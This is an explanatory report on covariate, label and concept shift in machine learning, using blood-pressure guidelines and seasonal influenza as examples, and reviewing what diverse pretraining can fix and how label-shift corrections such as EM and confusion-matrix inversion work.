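# Concept Shift and Label Shift as Limits on What Diverse Pretraining Data Can Fix

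## Inputs, labels and three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. A program that reads chest X-rays may be trained on one hospital's archive and then used in another hospital, and a spam filter trained on last year's mail has to sort this year's. Accuracy often falls as a result, and researchers have sorted the causes into three types. The inputs may look different, the classes may occur in different proportions, or the same input may need a different label.

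A common remedy for distribution shift is to pretrain on very large and varied data, in the hope that little in the new setting will be unfamiliar. How well this works depends on the type of shift, so the types need exact definitions.

### What a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, written x, and returns a label, written y, from a fixed list. For example, a classifier could take a blood pressure reading and return "hypertension" or "no hypertension". The reading consists of the systolic pressure (when the heart contracts) and the diastolic pressure (between beats), both in millimetres of mercury, so "134/76" means 134 systolic and 76 diastolic.

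A single blood pressure reading does not determine the label, which is whether the patient has hypertension. The current US guideline, the *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025), bases a patient's category on the average of at least two careful readings from at least two occasions. Someone whose cuff shows 131/78 today may average 127/77 over the month. A patient with a given reading therefore has some probability of hypertension, equal to the share of all patients with that reading who have it. This is written p(y|x), "the probability of y given x". When labels are certain, p(y|x) is always 0 or 1 and amounts to an ordinary rule. Whether or not labels are certain, p(y|x) is called the labeling function.

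Learning a task, as Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sets it out, means approximating p(y|x) from a finite number of labeled pairs (x, y). The developer chooses a model with adjustable parameters θ and a loss ℓ_θ(x, y), a number that grows as the model's output departs from the recorded label. Training then adjusts θ to make the average loss over the n training pairs small:

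(1/n) Σ ℓ_θ(x_i, y_i)

This average estimates what the developer cares about, the expected loss over the whole distribution p that the pairs came from. With the logarithmic loss, a standard choice for classifiers, the function with the lowest expected loss is p(y|x). If 60 of every 100 patients with a reading of 131/78 have hypertension, the best output for that reading is 0.6.

All this assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training pairs. A domain is a setting that data come from, such as one hospital, country, year or annotation project. The source is the domain or domains that the training pairs come from, and the target is the domain where people use the model. When source and target differ, a low loss on the source no longer guarantees a low loss on the target.

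Many current models are trained in two rounds. In pretraining, developers train a model on large, varied data, often without labels for any particular task; a language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training the same model on labeled examples of one task. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "foundation model" for a large pretrained network that can serve as the base for many tasks. For the blood-pressure classifier, fine-tuning supplies the pairs of reading and diagnosis from which the model learns the threshold. Pretraining mainly supplies a wider range of inputs, along with any text about hypertension in the data.

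### One distribution, written two ways

Every pair has a joint probability p(x, y), the share of all cases that have input x and label y. Elementary probability allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The first product multiplies how common a reading is by how often that reading carries the label. The second multiplies how common the label is (the class proportions, or prevalence) by how common the reading is within that class. Both products are valid for any data. Michel classifies shifts by which factor changes between source and target. In the table, q marks a factor that has changed, and "covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.

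| Kind of shift | Source | Target | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) p(y\|x) | q(x) p(y\|x) | the labeling function |
| Label shift | p(y) p(x\|y) | q(y) p(x\|y) | the way each class looks |
| Concept shift | p(x) p(y\|x) | p(x) q(y\|x) | in the pure case, the inputs |

The last column is the most important for telling the shifts apart. Because p(y) is the sum of p(x) p(y|x) over all inputs, a covariate shift normally changes the class proportions as well. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) equals p(y) p(x|y) / p(x), so a label shift normally changes p(y|x). A change in the proportion of hypertensive patients is therefore not enough to identify the kind of shift. One also has to know whether p(y|x) or p(x|y) stayed the same.

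### Older patients

Suppose a classifier is trained on records from a university health service and then used at a clinic for retired people. Jones and colleagues report that systolic pressure in a population tends to rise steadily to the end of life, while diastolic pressure rises until the fifth decade, levels off for about ten years and then declines. The clinic's systolic readings are therefore higher than the students', but its diastolic readings are not correspondingly higher, so p(x) changes. The threshold for hypertension is the same at 20 as at 78, so a given reading still gets the same label, which makes this a covariate shift.

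The class proportions change a lot. In the US survey data for 2017 to 2020 that Jones and colleagues reproduce, 20.3% of men aged 18 to 29 had hypertension, against 83.7% of men aged 75 to 80; for women the figures were 9.0% and 84.8%. (These counts include people on medication whose blood pressure is now normal, so the survey's label depends on more than the blood pressure reading.) This is still not label shift, because the hypertensive patients in the two places have different distributions of readings. If the classifier does worse at the clinic, it is because it had few training examples in the range where most of the clinic's readings fall.

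### Influenza in January

A disease and its symptom illustrate label shift better. Suppose the input is the body temperature of a patient who sees a doctor for a cough, and the label is influenza or some other infection. During a winter epidemic, a larger share of these patients have influenza, but influenza causes fever just as often as it did in July. So p(y) has changed while p(x|y) has stayed the same. Michel remarks that label shift is most relevant when the label causes the input, as an illness causes its symptoms.

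A fever is more likely to mean influenza in January than in July because influenza is more common in January. The probability p(y|x) rises for every feverish patient, although the definition of influenza and the symptoms it causes have not changed. A developer who knows or can estimate the new proportion of patients with influenza can correct the classifier's outputs for it. If a new strain caused fever less often, p(x|y) would change too, and that correction would no longer be enough.

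Yang and colleagues define concept shift as any change in p(y|x), which is too wide for some purposes because it includes the January fever. From here on, this report uses "concept shift" only for changes in p(y|x) that class proportions alone do not explain. The distribution of inputs may change at the same time. The table shows concept shift in isolation, but two real hospitals probably differ in several factors at once.

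### A lower threshold

In 2017 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology lowered the US threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, according to HealthDay's *New Blood Pressure Guidelines Highlight Lifestyle Changes, Tailored Treatment*. Reaching either number is enough for the diagnosis. A patient who averaged 134/76 before and after the change was reclassified as having hypertension, even though neither the patient's arteries nor the blood pressure cuff had changed.

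The affected readings are those with a systolic value of 130 to 139 or a diastolic value of 80 to 89, provided that systolic is below 140 and diastolic is below 90. For these readings p(y|x) went from near 0 to near 1, and for all others it barely changed. The class called "hypertension" now also contains milder readings, so p(x|y) changed too, and adjusting for class proportions would not account for the difference. This is concept shift, and more specifically annotation shift, since the cause lies in how doctors assign the label and not in the thing they are labeling.

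The United States still uses the lower threshold. Jones and colleagues, whose guideline replaced the 2017 one, define stage 1 hypertension as 130 to 139 systolic or 80 to 89 diastolic, and stage 2 as at least 140 systolic or 90 diastolic. These criteria are unchanged from 2017, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025).

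Europe did not follow. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) kept hypertension at 140/90 and added a category below it, "elevated blood pressure", for 120 to 139 systolic or 70 to 89 diastolic. When van den Born, Bejan-Angoulvant and colleagues (2025), in *Targets for treatment and optimal strategies for managing hypertension in 2025*, compared four recent guidelines, only the American one used 130/80. The International Society of Hypertension revised its own guideline in October 2026 and again left the diagnosis at 140/90, according to the Argentine news site Infobae's *Niveles más bajos y tratamiento precoz* (2026), though it widened the band just below. Here is what two readings amount to under each set of rules:

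| Rules | Hypertension from | 134/76 | 118/72 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, before 2017 | 140/90 | not hypertension | not hypertension | HealthDay |
| United States, 2017 and 2025 | 130/80 | stage 1 hypertension | normal | Jones and colleagues |
| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | 140/90 | elevated | elevated | European Society of Cardiology |
| European Society of Hypertension, 2023 | 140/90 | high-normal | below high-normal | van den Born and colleagues |
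| International Society of Hypertension, 2026 | 140/90 | elevated | below elevated | Infobae |

The last reading, 118/72, is normal in the United States but elevated under the European cardiologists' rules, because their new category starts at a diastolic value of 70. The American rules set a lower threshold for hypertension, yet they class some readings as normal that the European rules class as elevated. A developer therefore could not get from one set of labels to the other by making the classifier generally more or less cautious.

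The guidelines give little reason to expect that even a good model could work out from the readings alone where the threshold ought to be. Jones and colleagues describe the link between pressure and cardiovascular disease as continuous and graded, with risk roughly doubling for each additional 20 mmHg systolic and 10 mmHg diastolic. They call their choice of categories a "pragmatic interpretation" of risk and of the benefits seen in trials. McEvoy, a chair of the European Society of Cardiology's task force, likewise places the risk on a continuous scale in the *2024 ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines for the management of elevated blood pressure*. Neither account describes a step in the risk at 130 or 140 that a model could find, and the two committees set different thresholds after looking at much the same curve.

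The answer also depends on what the label is. If y were "has a heart attack within ten years", moving the diagnostic threshold would not change the labeling function unless it changed who received treatment.

### Mixed records

Michel also lists subpopulation shift, in which the training data are a mixture of several domains and only the weights of the mixture change. It can be any of the three kinds above, or a combination. If p(y|x) is the same in every domain, changing the weights doesn't affect it, and the result is a covariate shift.

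Suppose American clinics label an average reading of 134/76 as hypertension and European clinics don't. In a pool of records with no column for country, 80% of the patients with that reading come from European clinics and 20% from American ones, so p(hypertension | 134/76) is 0.2. In a second pool, split evenly, it is 0.5. The probability changes even though neither definition does, because the input omits the country, which affects the label.

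### Names

Papers use the names of these shifts inconsistently, so a reader who relies on the names alone will sometimes misread a paper. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but their meanings stay the same. It is also called "prior probability shift", "prior shift" and "prevalence shift", and these synonyms are harmless. But some authors write of a "shift in the labels", or of labels that change, when they mean concept shift. For example, a caption in Yang and colleagues' survey explains concept shift as two classes merging into one "when labels change".

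"Concept drift" usually refers to change over time. The question "Which team does Messi play for?", one of Yang and colleagues' examples, fits this usage. The answer was Paris Saint-Germain until 2023 and Inter Miami afterwards, so a model trained on older text is likely to give the old answer. The 2017 change to the US threshold is also concept drift. The present difference between American and European clinics is concept shift without drift, since both rules are in force at the same time.

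"Posterior drift" and "Y|X-shift" are near synonyms of concept shift. Both refer to changes in p(y|x), which statisticians call the posterior. Some authors include changes caused by shifting class proportions, and others do not. "Conditional shift" is the most ambiguous of these terms. Yang and colleagues use it as another name for concept shift, but elsewhere in the literature it means a change in p(x|y). Checking which factor is held fixed in a paper's formula is the reliable way to tell how any of these terms is being used.

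A pretraining collection can contain readings from patients of every age, from epidemic and non-epidemic years, and from countries that disagree about whether 130/80 counts as hypertension. Which of these failures can that variety fix?

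## When only the inputs change: what pretraining can fix

Pretraining on varied data helps when the target contains inputs that the fine-tuning data never covered and the labeling function is the same in both places. The blood pressure classifier trained at the university health service and used at the clinic for retired people is an example. Suppose the student records contain no systolic reading above 150. A classifier that flags every reading from 130 upwards and one that flags only readings between 130 and 150 do equally well on those records, so fine-tuning on them can't distinguish the two. At the clinic, where readings of 170 are common, the second classifier fails to flag them. A model pretrained on readings from patients of all ages is more likely to learn the first rule, and what it learned about 170 elsewhere also holds at the clinic because the diagnostic rule is the same.

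*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (Naganuma et al., 2025) found that larger models and bigger pretraining sets improved accuracy on data from outside the training distribution. They also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examines which failures pretraining can repair and which remain however large the pretraining set is. Its rule of thumb is that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. If nine in ten of the cats in a fine-tuning set are indoors and nine in ten of the dogs are outdoors, a model will probably use the background to tell them apart, and then fail on an outdoor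 cat.

### What the starting weights decide

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first prove a version of this for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. An input x is a list of d numbers and the label y is either +1 or −1. The classifier has d weights, w, and predicts +1 when the score w·x is positive. Its loss on the fine-tuning data is

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

Gradient descent starts from initial weights, w_init, and moves them step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. w_init is either random, when training from scratch, or the weights produced by pretraining.

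The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, which means that some kinds of variation are missing from them. The other is that the loss has a minimum. (It has none if a linear classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, because larger weights then always give a lower loss.) With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

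ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W)

Here w* lies inside W and depends only on the fine-tuning data.

The gradient of this loss is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by some number, so every step moves the weights in a direction that lies within W. The part of w_init at right angles to W therefore never changes during training. Within W the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and the part of the weights in W converges to that point from any start.

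For example, suppose a classifier separates dogs (+1) from cats (−1) using two measurements, snout length a and the graininess b that a photo gets in poor light. All the fine-tuning photos are from daytime, so b is always 0. Suppose these photos push the weight on a to 2. Random initial weights of (0.3, −1.5) become (2, −1.5). Pretraining that included night photos might have produced initial weights of (0.9, 0), which become (2, 0). The two classifiers give every daytime photo the same score. But a night photo of a dog, with a = 1 and b = 2, scores 2 − 3 = −1 (cat) with the random start and 2 (dog) with the pretrained start.

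So pretraining makes no difference inside W, where the fine-tuning data determine everything, but outside W the initial weights can help or hurt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and others in which a model pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, stayed highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on photos with no tennis-ball class. A model trained from scratch on the same fine-tuning photos was not particularly sensitive to tennis balls.

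The theorem concerns missing directions, not missing ranges of values. For a linear classifier, a systolic reading of 170 lies in the same direction as one of 120, so the student records would determine the score for 170 too. Deep networks are more flexible, and nobody has proved the theorem for them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use it to guide their experiments, with two looser terms. A shift is in-support if any input that could come from the target could also reasonably have come from the source, and out-of-support otherwise. They hypothesize that pretraining improves robustness only to out-of-support shifts.

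### Effective robustness

A pretrained model is often more accurate on the source as well as on the target, so a higher accuracy on the target doesn't by itself show that the model copes better with the shift. Effective robustness separates the two. Models trained from scratch tend to fall on a straight line when researchers plot their target accuracy against their source accuracy, provided they first rescale both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function:

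Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

The line is fitted to models trained from scratch and predicts target accuracy from source accuracy. Effective robustness is a model's actual target accuracy minus that prediction. If models with 80% source accuracy normally get 50% on the target, a pretrained model with 80% source accuracy and 62% target accuracy has an effective robustness of 12 percentage points. A pretrained model that gets 85% on the source and 57% on the target has none if the line predicts 57% at that source accuracy.

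Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted such lines to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, against them. They tested the models on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, and ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of the same classes. Some of the pretrained models were far above the line on ImageNet Sketch, but the best of the 55 was 1.80 percentage points above it on ImageNet-V2. Lack of scale is unlikely to explain the small gain on ImageNet-V2, because the 55 included a model with a billion parameters, pretrained on two billion image-text pairs.

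### Four altered versions of ImageNet

ImageNet-V2 and the sketches differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, so the researchers also created shifts by altering ImageNet. In two of these, the target contained nothing that the source lacked.

| Shift | Source | Target | New kinds of input? | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | half the images have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | every image has a random tint | no | close to zero |
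| Class frequencies | 500 classes are rare and 500 common | the rare and common classes trade places | no | close to zero |
| Unseen tint | no tint | every image has a random tint | yes | substantial |
| Flip | upright images | upside-down images | yes | substantial |

The baseline was a single image network trained from scratch and evaluated at different points in its training, because training many separate networks would have taken too much compute. The researchers compared it with two pretrained networks of the same size, one of them CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. The pattern was the same with standard fine-tuning and with two gentler variants that first prepare the last layer.

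The result also held when the researchers varied the strength of the bias, except that pretraining gave some effective robustness when 90% of the source images had the tint of their class. Images with a random tint were then so rare in the source that the shift was nearly out-of-support, and the researchers suggest that the pretrained models extrapolated better from the few there were.

Pretraining gave no protection against the change in class frequencies, but this is label shift, which a formula can correct without new training.

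The misleading tint is harder to reconcile with the usual account of what pretraining does. A green-tinted dog is a dog in both the source and the target, so the labeling function is constant and this is covariate shift, yet pretraining didn't help. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe covariate shift as typically in-support. Varied pretraining therefore fixes only the part of covariate shift that comes from unfamiliar inputs. A model can also fail on familiar inputs because it learned from the fine-tuning data to rely on the wrong feature.

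### Sorting natural images

Natural shifts are rarely purely in-support or out-of-support. To test the hypothesis on them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues split three target datasets into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that could not. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from target images and used its output to estimate the ratio of each target image's probability under ImageNet to its probability under the target distribution. They counted images with a ratio of at least 0.2 as in-support.

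| Target | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 |

On the sketches and ImageNet-R, the average effective robustness of the 55 pretrained models was small for in-support images and much larger for out-of-support images. Out-of-support images also tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement, so the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. This reduced the gap, but it remained large.

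This is decent support for the hypothesis, though weaker than the number of models suggests, because the in-support result for sketches rests on 162 images. On ImageNet-V2, the pretrained models gained very little on either the in-support or the out-of-support images. The out-of-support images there look much like the others, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that accuracy drops because the examples are harder, with extrapolation playing little part. So pretraining may not help with an image even when a statistical test classes it as out-of-support.

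### Sixty-four photographs

If pretraining and bias correction address separate failures, combining them should work better than either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images, with a source from 2002 to 2012 and a target from 2016 and 2017. A pretrained CLIP model has an advantage on the later years. To correct for the uneven coverage of regions, they retrained only the last layer on data that gave every region equal weight. Each method raised accuracy in the model's worst region, and combining them raised it most. Pretraining and reweighting mostly corrected errors on different images. The overlap was larger in an artificial test where every target image posed both problems. In that test, the combination had the highest accuracy on the target but not the highest effective robustness.

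They got a more striking result with hair color. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photos in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier can do well by treating "male" as a sign of "not blond", but it then does badly on blond men. A pretrained CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness.

The researchers then made a tiny dataset from CelebA photos of women. They used an image-editing model to change the hair from blond to brown or black, or the other way round, and left everything else untouched. They included both versions of each photo, so only hair color distinguished the two classes. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on 64 of these images gave high accuracy and high effective robustness, although the set contained no men. Models trained from scratch on the edited images also became more robust, but they needed many more examples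 to reach comparable accuracy, and they generalized less well from women to men.

The 64 images showed the model which feature the label depends on, and pretraining let it recognize that feature on faces unlike the ones in the set. Pretraining on a large collection had not been enough to override the bias in CelebA, but it made a very small set of well-chosen labeled images sufficient.

### Models that keep more of their pretraining

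Most of these results are for full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights until the model fits the source well, and the theorem likewise describes a model that has converged. Training that stops early or changes fewer weights can leave more of the pretrained model intact. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiment with the misleading tint, a CLIP model fine-tuned very gently kept substantial effective robustness even though the shift was in-support, but its accuracy was lower on both source and target. They also note that models used without any fine-tuning are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, and that averaging the two kinds can help with biased data because one of them has never been exposed to the bias.

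Later work also traces much of the trouble to fine-tuning. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* attributes the loss of robustness to optimization for a narrower distribution, and its title states that large pretraining datasets "Don't Always Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning". In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) split the difference between a language model's fine-tuned and original weights into components ordered by size, and discarded the smallest. On a benchmark of online comments, this cut the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They call the evidence preliminary. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three training methods on data with weak and strong spurious correlations, and found that the stronger correlations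 often but not always made the models worse.

Without fine-tuning, the biases that matter are those of the pretraining data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that classify images from a text description alone. One test, UrbanCars, pastes city cars and country cars onto city or country backgrounds, next to objects such as a traffic light or a cow, and scores each model by its accuracy on the worst combination. The number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ordinary ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with this score. The size of the pretraining set had correlations of 0.59 and 0.41 respectively. Curation seems to matter as well. Models pretrained on one filtered set of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion, though the two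 groups contain different models, so filtering may not account for all of the gap. More and better pretraining data can therefore reduce this kind of bias, at least when the model is not later fine-tuned on biased data.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the rule of thumb. The paper covers over 100,000 models trained on 168 pairs of source and target, and reports that pretraining on ImageNet improved performance for every type of shift, including spurious correlation. For a small standard network, pretraining raised average accuracy on the datasets with controlled shifts from 62.4% to 81.5%. Spurious correlation remained the hardest shift tested.

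Some of the disagreement arises because Jeon and colleagues report plain accuracy, which rises whenever pretraining makes a model better in general. Their training sets were also very small. Those for spurious correlation had 65 to 1,091 images, about 1% of which broke the correlation, so the smallest set had roughly one such image. That is close to the exception Cohen-Wang and colleagues found with 90% tinted images, where the shift is nearly out-of-support and pretraining can help. For a developer with 100 biased images, pretraining probably helps a good deal, but the bias will remain.

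### When the label changes too

None of these experiments changes the correct label of an image, so they do not directly measure concept shift. Near-zero effective robustness on a biased dataset is evidence about biased data.

The theorem applies to concept shift, though only in its own small setting. Since w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, two classifiers with different pretraining give the same answer for every input in W. Suppose a network behaves the same way, and a developer fine-tunes it on American records until it fits them. It will then label an average reading of 134/76 as hypertension. That label is wrong in a European clinic, and more pretraining data would not change it, even if the data included every European guideline. A model that has never been fitted to American records isn't tied to the American threshold, but it needs some other way to determine which threshold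 applies.

Biased data are easier to fix than a changed labeling rule. CelebA contains some blond men, and their labels are correct, so a developer can rebalance or edit the dataset until the right rule is clear from the data. Apart from errors, the American records contain no patients who average 134/76 and are labeled healthy, so rebalancing them cannot produce the European threshold.

The two problems can also occur together. Suppose a European clinic for retired people uses the classifier trained on American students. A reading of 172/96 is hypertension under both sets of rules, and pretraining makes the classifier more likely to get such readings right. It will misclassify 134/76 with or without pretraining. How much pretraining improves its accuracy at that clinic therefore depends on how many patients have readings the students never had, and how many have readings between the two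 thresholds.

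## Label shift: when the mix of classes changes

A formula can correct a classifier for label shift, such as the swapped class frequencies in ImageNet, where pretraining did not help. The hard part is finding the target's class proportions, which the formula requires.

### From July to January

In a simplified version of the earlier example of coughing patients, body temperature has two values, fever and no fever. Fever occurs in 80% of influenza cases and 10% of other infections, whatever the month. In July, 10% of the patients have influenza, so out of 1,000 patients, 80 have influenza with fever and 90 have another infection with fever. The probability of influenza given fever is therefore 80/170, or 47%. In January, half the patients have influenza, so out of 1,000 patients, 400 have influenza with fever and 50 have another infection with fever. The probability is then 400/450, or 89%.

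This way of counting requires p(x|y), the rate of fever in each class. For X-rays or text nobody can write p(x|y) down, but a classifier trained in July supplies p(y|x), and that is enough. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, apply Bayes' rule in both domains:

p_source(x|y) = p_source(y|x) p_source(x) / p_source(y)

p_target(x|y) = p_target(y|x) p_target(x) / p_target(y)

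Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for p_target(y|x) gives

p_target(y|x) = p_source(y|x) · [p_target(y) / p_source(y)] · [p_source(x) / p_target(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it only rescales the results. Without it, the formula is

p_target(y|x) ∝ p_source(y|x) · p_target(y) / p_source(y)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for each class and divide each result by the total. For a feverish patient in January, the right-hand side is 0.47 × 0.5/0.1 = 2.35 for influenza and 0.53 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.29 for other infections. Dividing 2.35 by their sum gives 0.89, the same answer as before.

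Saerens and colleagues had case-control studies in mind, where researchers recruit as many sick people as healthy ones. A classifier trained on data from such a study of influenza would give every patient with a fever a probability of 89%, and a doctor using it in July, when flu is less common, would have to lower that to 47%.

The correction can change decisions as well as probabilities. In July, a classifier that picks the more probable label never diagnoses influenza, because even a fever only raises the probability to 47%, and it is right about 90% of the patients. Without the correction, it is right about only 50% of them in January. With the correction, it diagnoses influenza in every feverish patient and is right about 80% of the influenza cases and 90% of the others, or 85% overall. No classifier that uses only fever can do better in January. Even a perfect correction leaves accuracy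 five points below July's, because an even mix of classes is harder to classify.

### Where the classes overlap

If the input determines the label, p(y|x) is 0 or 1, and the formula does not change it. Suppose the records also included a laboratory test that was positive for every patient with influenza and for no one else. A patient with a positive test would have influenza in July or in January, so the epidemic would not change the labeling function. The correction is also small for patients who are nearly certain to have influenza. Raising the prevalence from 10% to 50% moves a probability of 99% to 99.9%, but it moves a probability of 47% to 89%.

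Most ImageNet photographs have one clear label, but a trained network can still give several classes similar probabilities. It then tends to predict whichever class was more common in its training data, so class proportions matter even for images that a person would label without hesitation. Pretraining helps indirectly, because a model that separates the classes better has fewer uncertain cases and so loses less accuracy when the proportions change.

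### A fact about the place of use

Diverse pretraining data cannot supply the class proportions for the place and time where the model is used. A fever looks the same in July and January, so the input does not reveal the prevalence of the disease. Records from every month and every hospital would cover many different prevalences, but the model would still need information about which one applies at this clinic this week. If the records carry no date or place, the model will learn an average, as with the pooled American and European records. Adding the date to the input would capture the usual seasonal changes, but not an epidemic that arrives six weeks early.

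Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, reason that CLIP's training data come from so many sources that they probably cover the target's inputs, which would leave label shift as the main cause of CLIP's errors. They base their method on this premise but don't test it. The premise also leaves out the biases that CLIP picks up from its data and any change in the labeling rule.

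The developer therefore has to get the class proportions from the target. Sometimes a public health agency publishes them. Otherwise the developer has to estimate them from the target's inputs, usually without labels.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which show pneumonia. In January, it classifies 5% of patients as having pneumonia. That 5% isn't the true prevalence because the classifier makes mistakes, but the developer knows from labeled source data how often it makes each kind of mistake.

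Suppose a classifier reports influenza whenever a patient has a fever. It reports influenza for 80% of influenza cases and 10% of the others, and under label shift these two rates are the same in the target. If 45% of the target's patients have a fever, the prevalence π must satisfy

0.45 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

so π = 0.35/0.7 = 50%. With k classes there are k such equations. Their coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class, and solving the equations amounts to inverting the matrix. The idea is older than machine learning, and Lipton and colleagues trace it to a 1966 epidemiology paper on screening tests.

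The method requires label shift, at least some source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and an invertible matrix. It can still work if the classifier is biased or its probabilities are badly calibrated, but a weak classifier makes the estimate unstable. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of feverish patients becomes an error of 1.4 points in prevalence, because the equation divides by 0.7. With 200 patients, the estimate of 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. If fever occurred in 30% of influenza cases and 25% of other infections, the divisor would be 0.05, and a one-point error would become a 20-point error. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version, in which the error bound grows as the matrix comes closer to having no inverse. Improving the classifier, through pretraining or otherwise, therefore reduces the number of target cases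 needed to estimate the proportions.

### Expectation-maximization

Saerens and colleagues proposed a method that uses the classifier's probabilities. Expectation-maximization (EM) begins with the source proportions as a guess. It corrects every target patient's probability using the reweighting formula and that guess, then takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. For a January clinic where 45% of the patients have a fever, it goes like this:

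| Round | Guess at prevalence | Influenza given fever | Influenza given no fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| 2 | 22% | 70% | 6% |
| 3 | 35% | 81% | 11% |
| 4 | 42% | 85% | 14% |
| 5 | 46% | 87% | 16% |
| Limit | 50% | 89% | 18% |

EM converges to the class proportions under which the target's inputs are most likely. Saerens and colleagues tested EM and the confusion-matrix method on artificial data, using a network trained on two equally common classes. When the first class made up only 10% of the test cases, EM estimated its share at 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%. Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true proportions would have raised it to 94.0%. When each class made up 40% to 60% of the test cases, the correction made almost no difference.

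EM averages the classifier's probabilities, so they must be well calibrated, but those of modern networks often are not. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) recalibrated the outputs on held-out source data, with a separate offset for each class, before running EM. EM then did better than confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans. They also proved that the likelihood has no lower local maxima where EM could get stuck, a possibility Saerens and colleagues had left open.

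These two approaches still dominate, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026). The paper proposes an alternative that starts with the cases the classifier is most confident about and updates the estimated class proportions one case at a time. This method needs a weaker form of calibration than EM, and it gave more accurate estimates in the paper's tests on digits and small photographs.

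### Three explanations for the same fevers

Both methods assume that p(x|y) has stayed the same. If a new strain of influenza caused fever in only 60% of cases, and half the patients had it, 35% of the patients would have a fever and both methods would estimate the prevalence of influenza at 36% instead of 50%.

A larger problem is that several explanations may fit the target's inputs. For example, a clinic might know only that 17% of its coughing patients had a fever in July and 45% do now.

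| What changed | Kind of shift | Prevalence of influenza | Influenza given fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| An influenza epidemic, with the usual symptoms | label shift | 50% | 89% |
| A telephone service now keeps many patients without fever at home | covariate shift | 22% | 47% |
| Another infection is spreading, and 41% of patients without influenza have a fever | concept shift | 10% | 18% |

The unlabeled data are identical in all three rows. A developer who assumes label shift will give feverish patients a probability of 89%. If another infection is the cause, the true figure is 18%, and the uncorrected 47% is much closer. Lipton and colleagues therefore call the task impossible without assumptions about how the distribution changes.

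A wrong label-shift assumption is easier to catch when the inputs contain more information. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the labeled source cases to match the estimated class proportions, then checking whether the weighted inputs resemble the target's. With fever alone this check is nearly useless, since any fever rate between 10% and 80% fits some prevalence. If the records also listed sore throats and rashes, an epidemic of another infection would probably produce combinations of symptoms that no mixture of July's two classes could match. A good match supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because two different changes can produce the same inputs.

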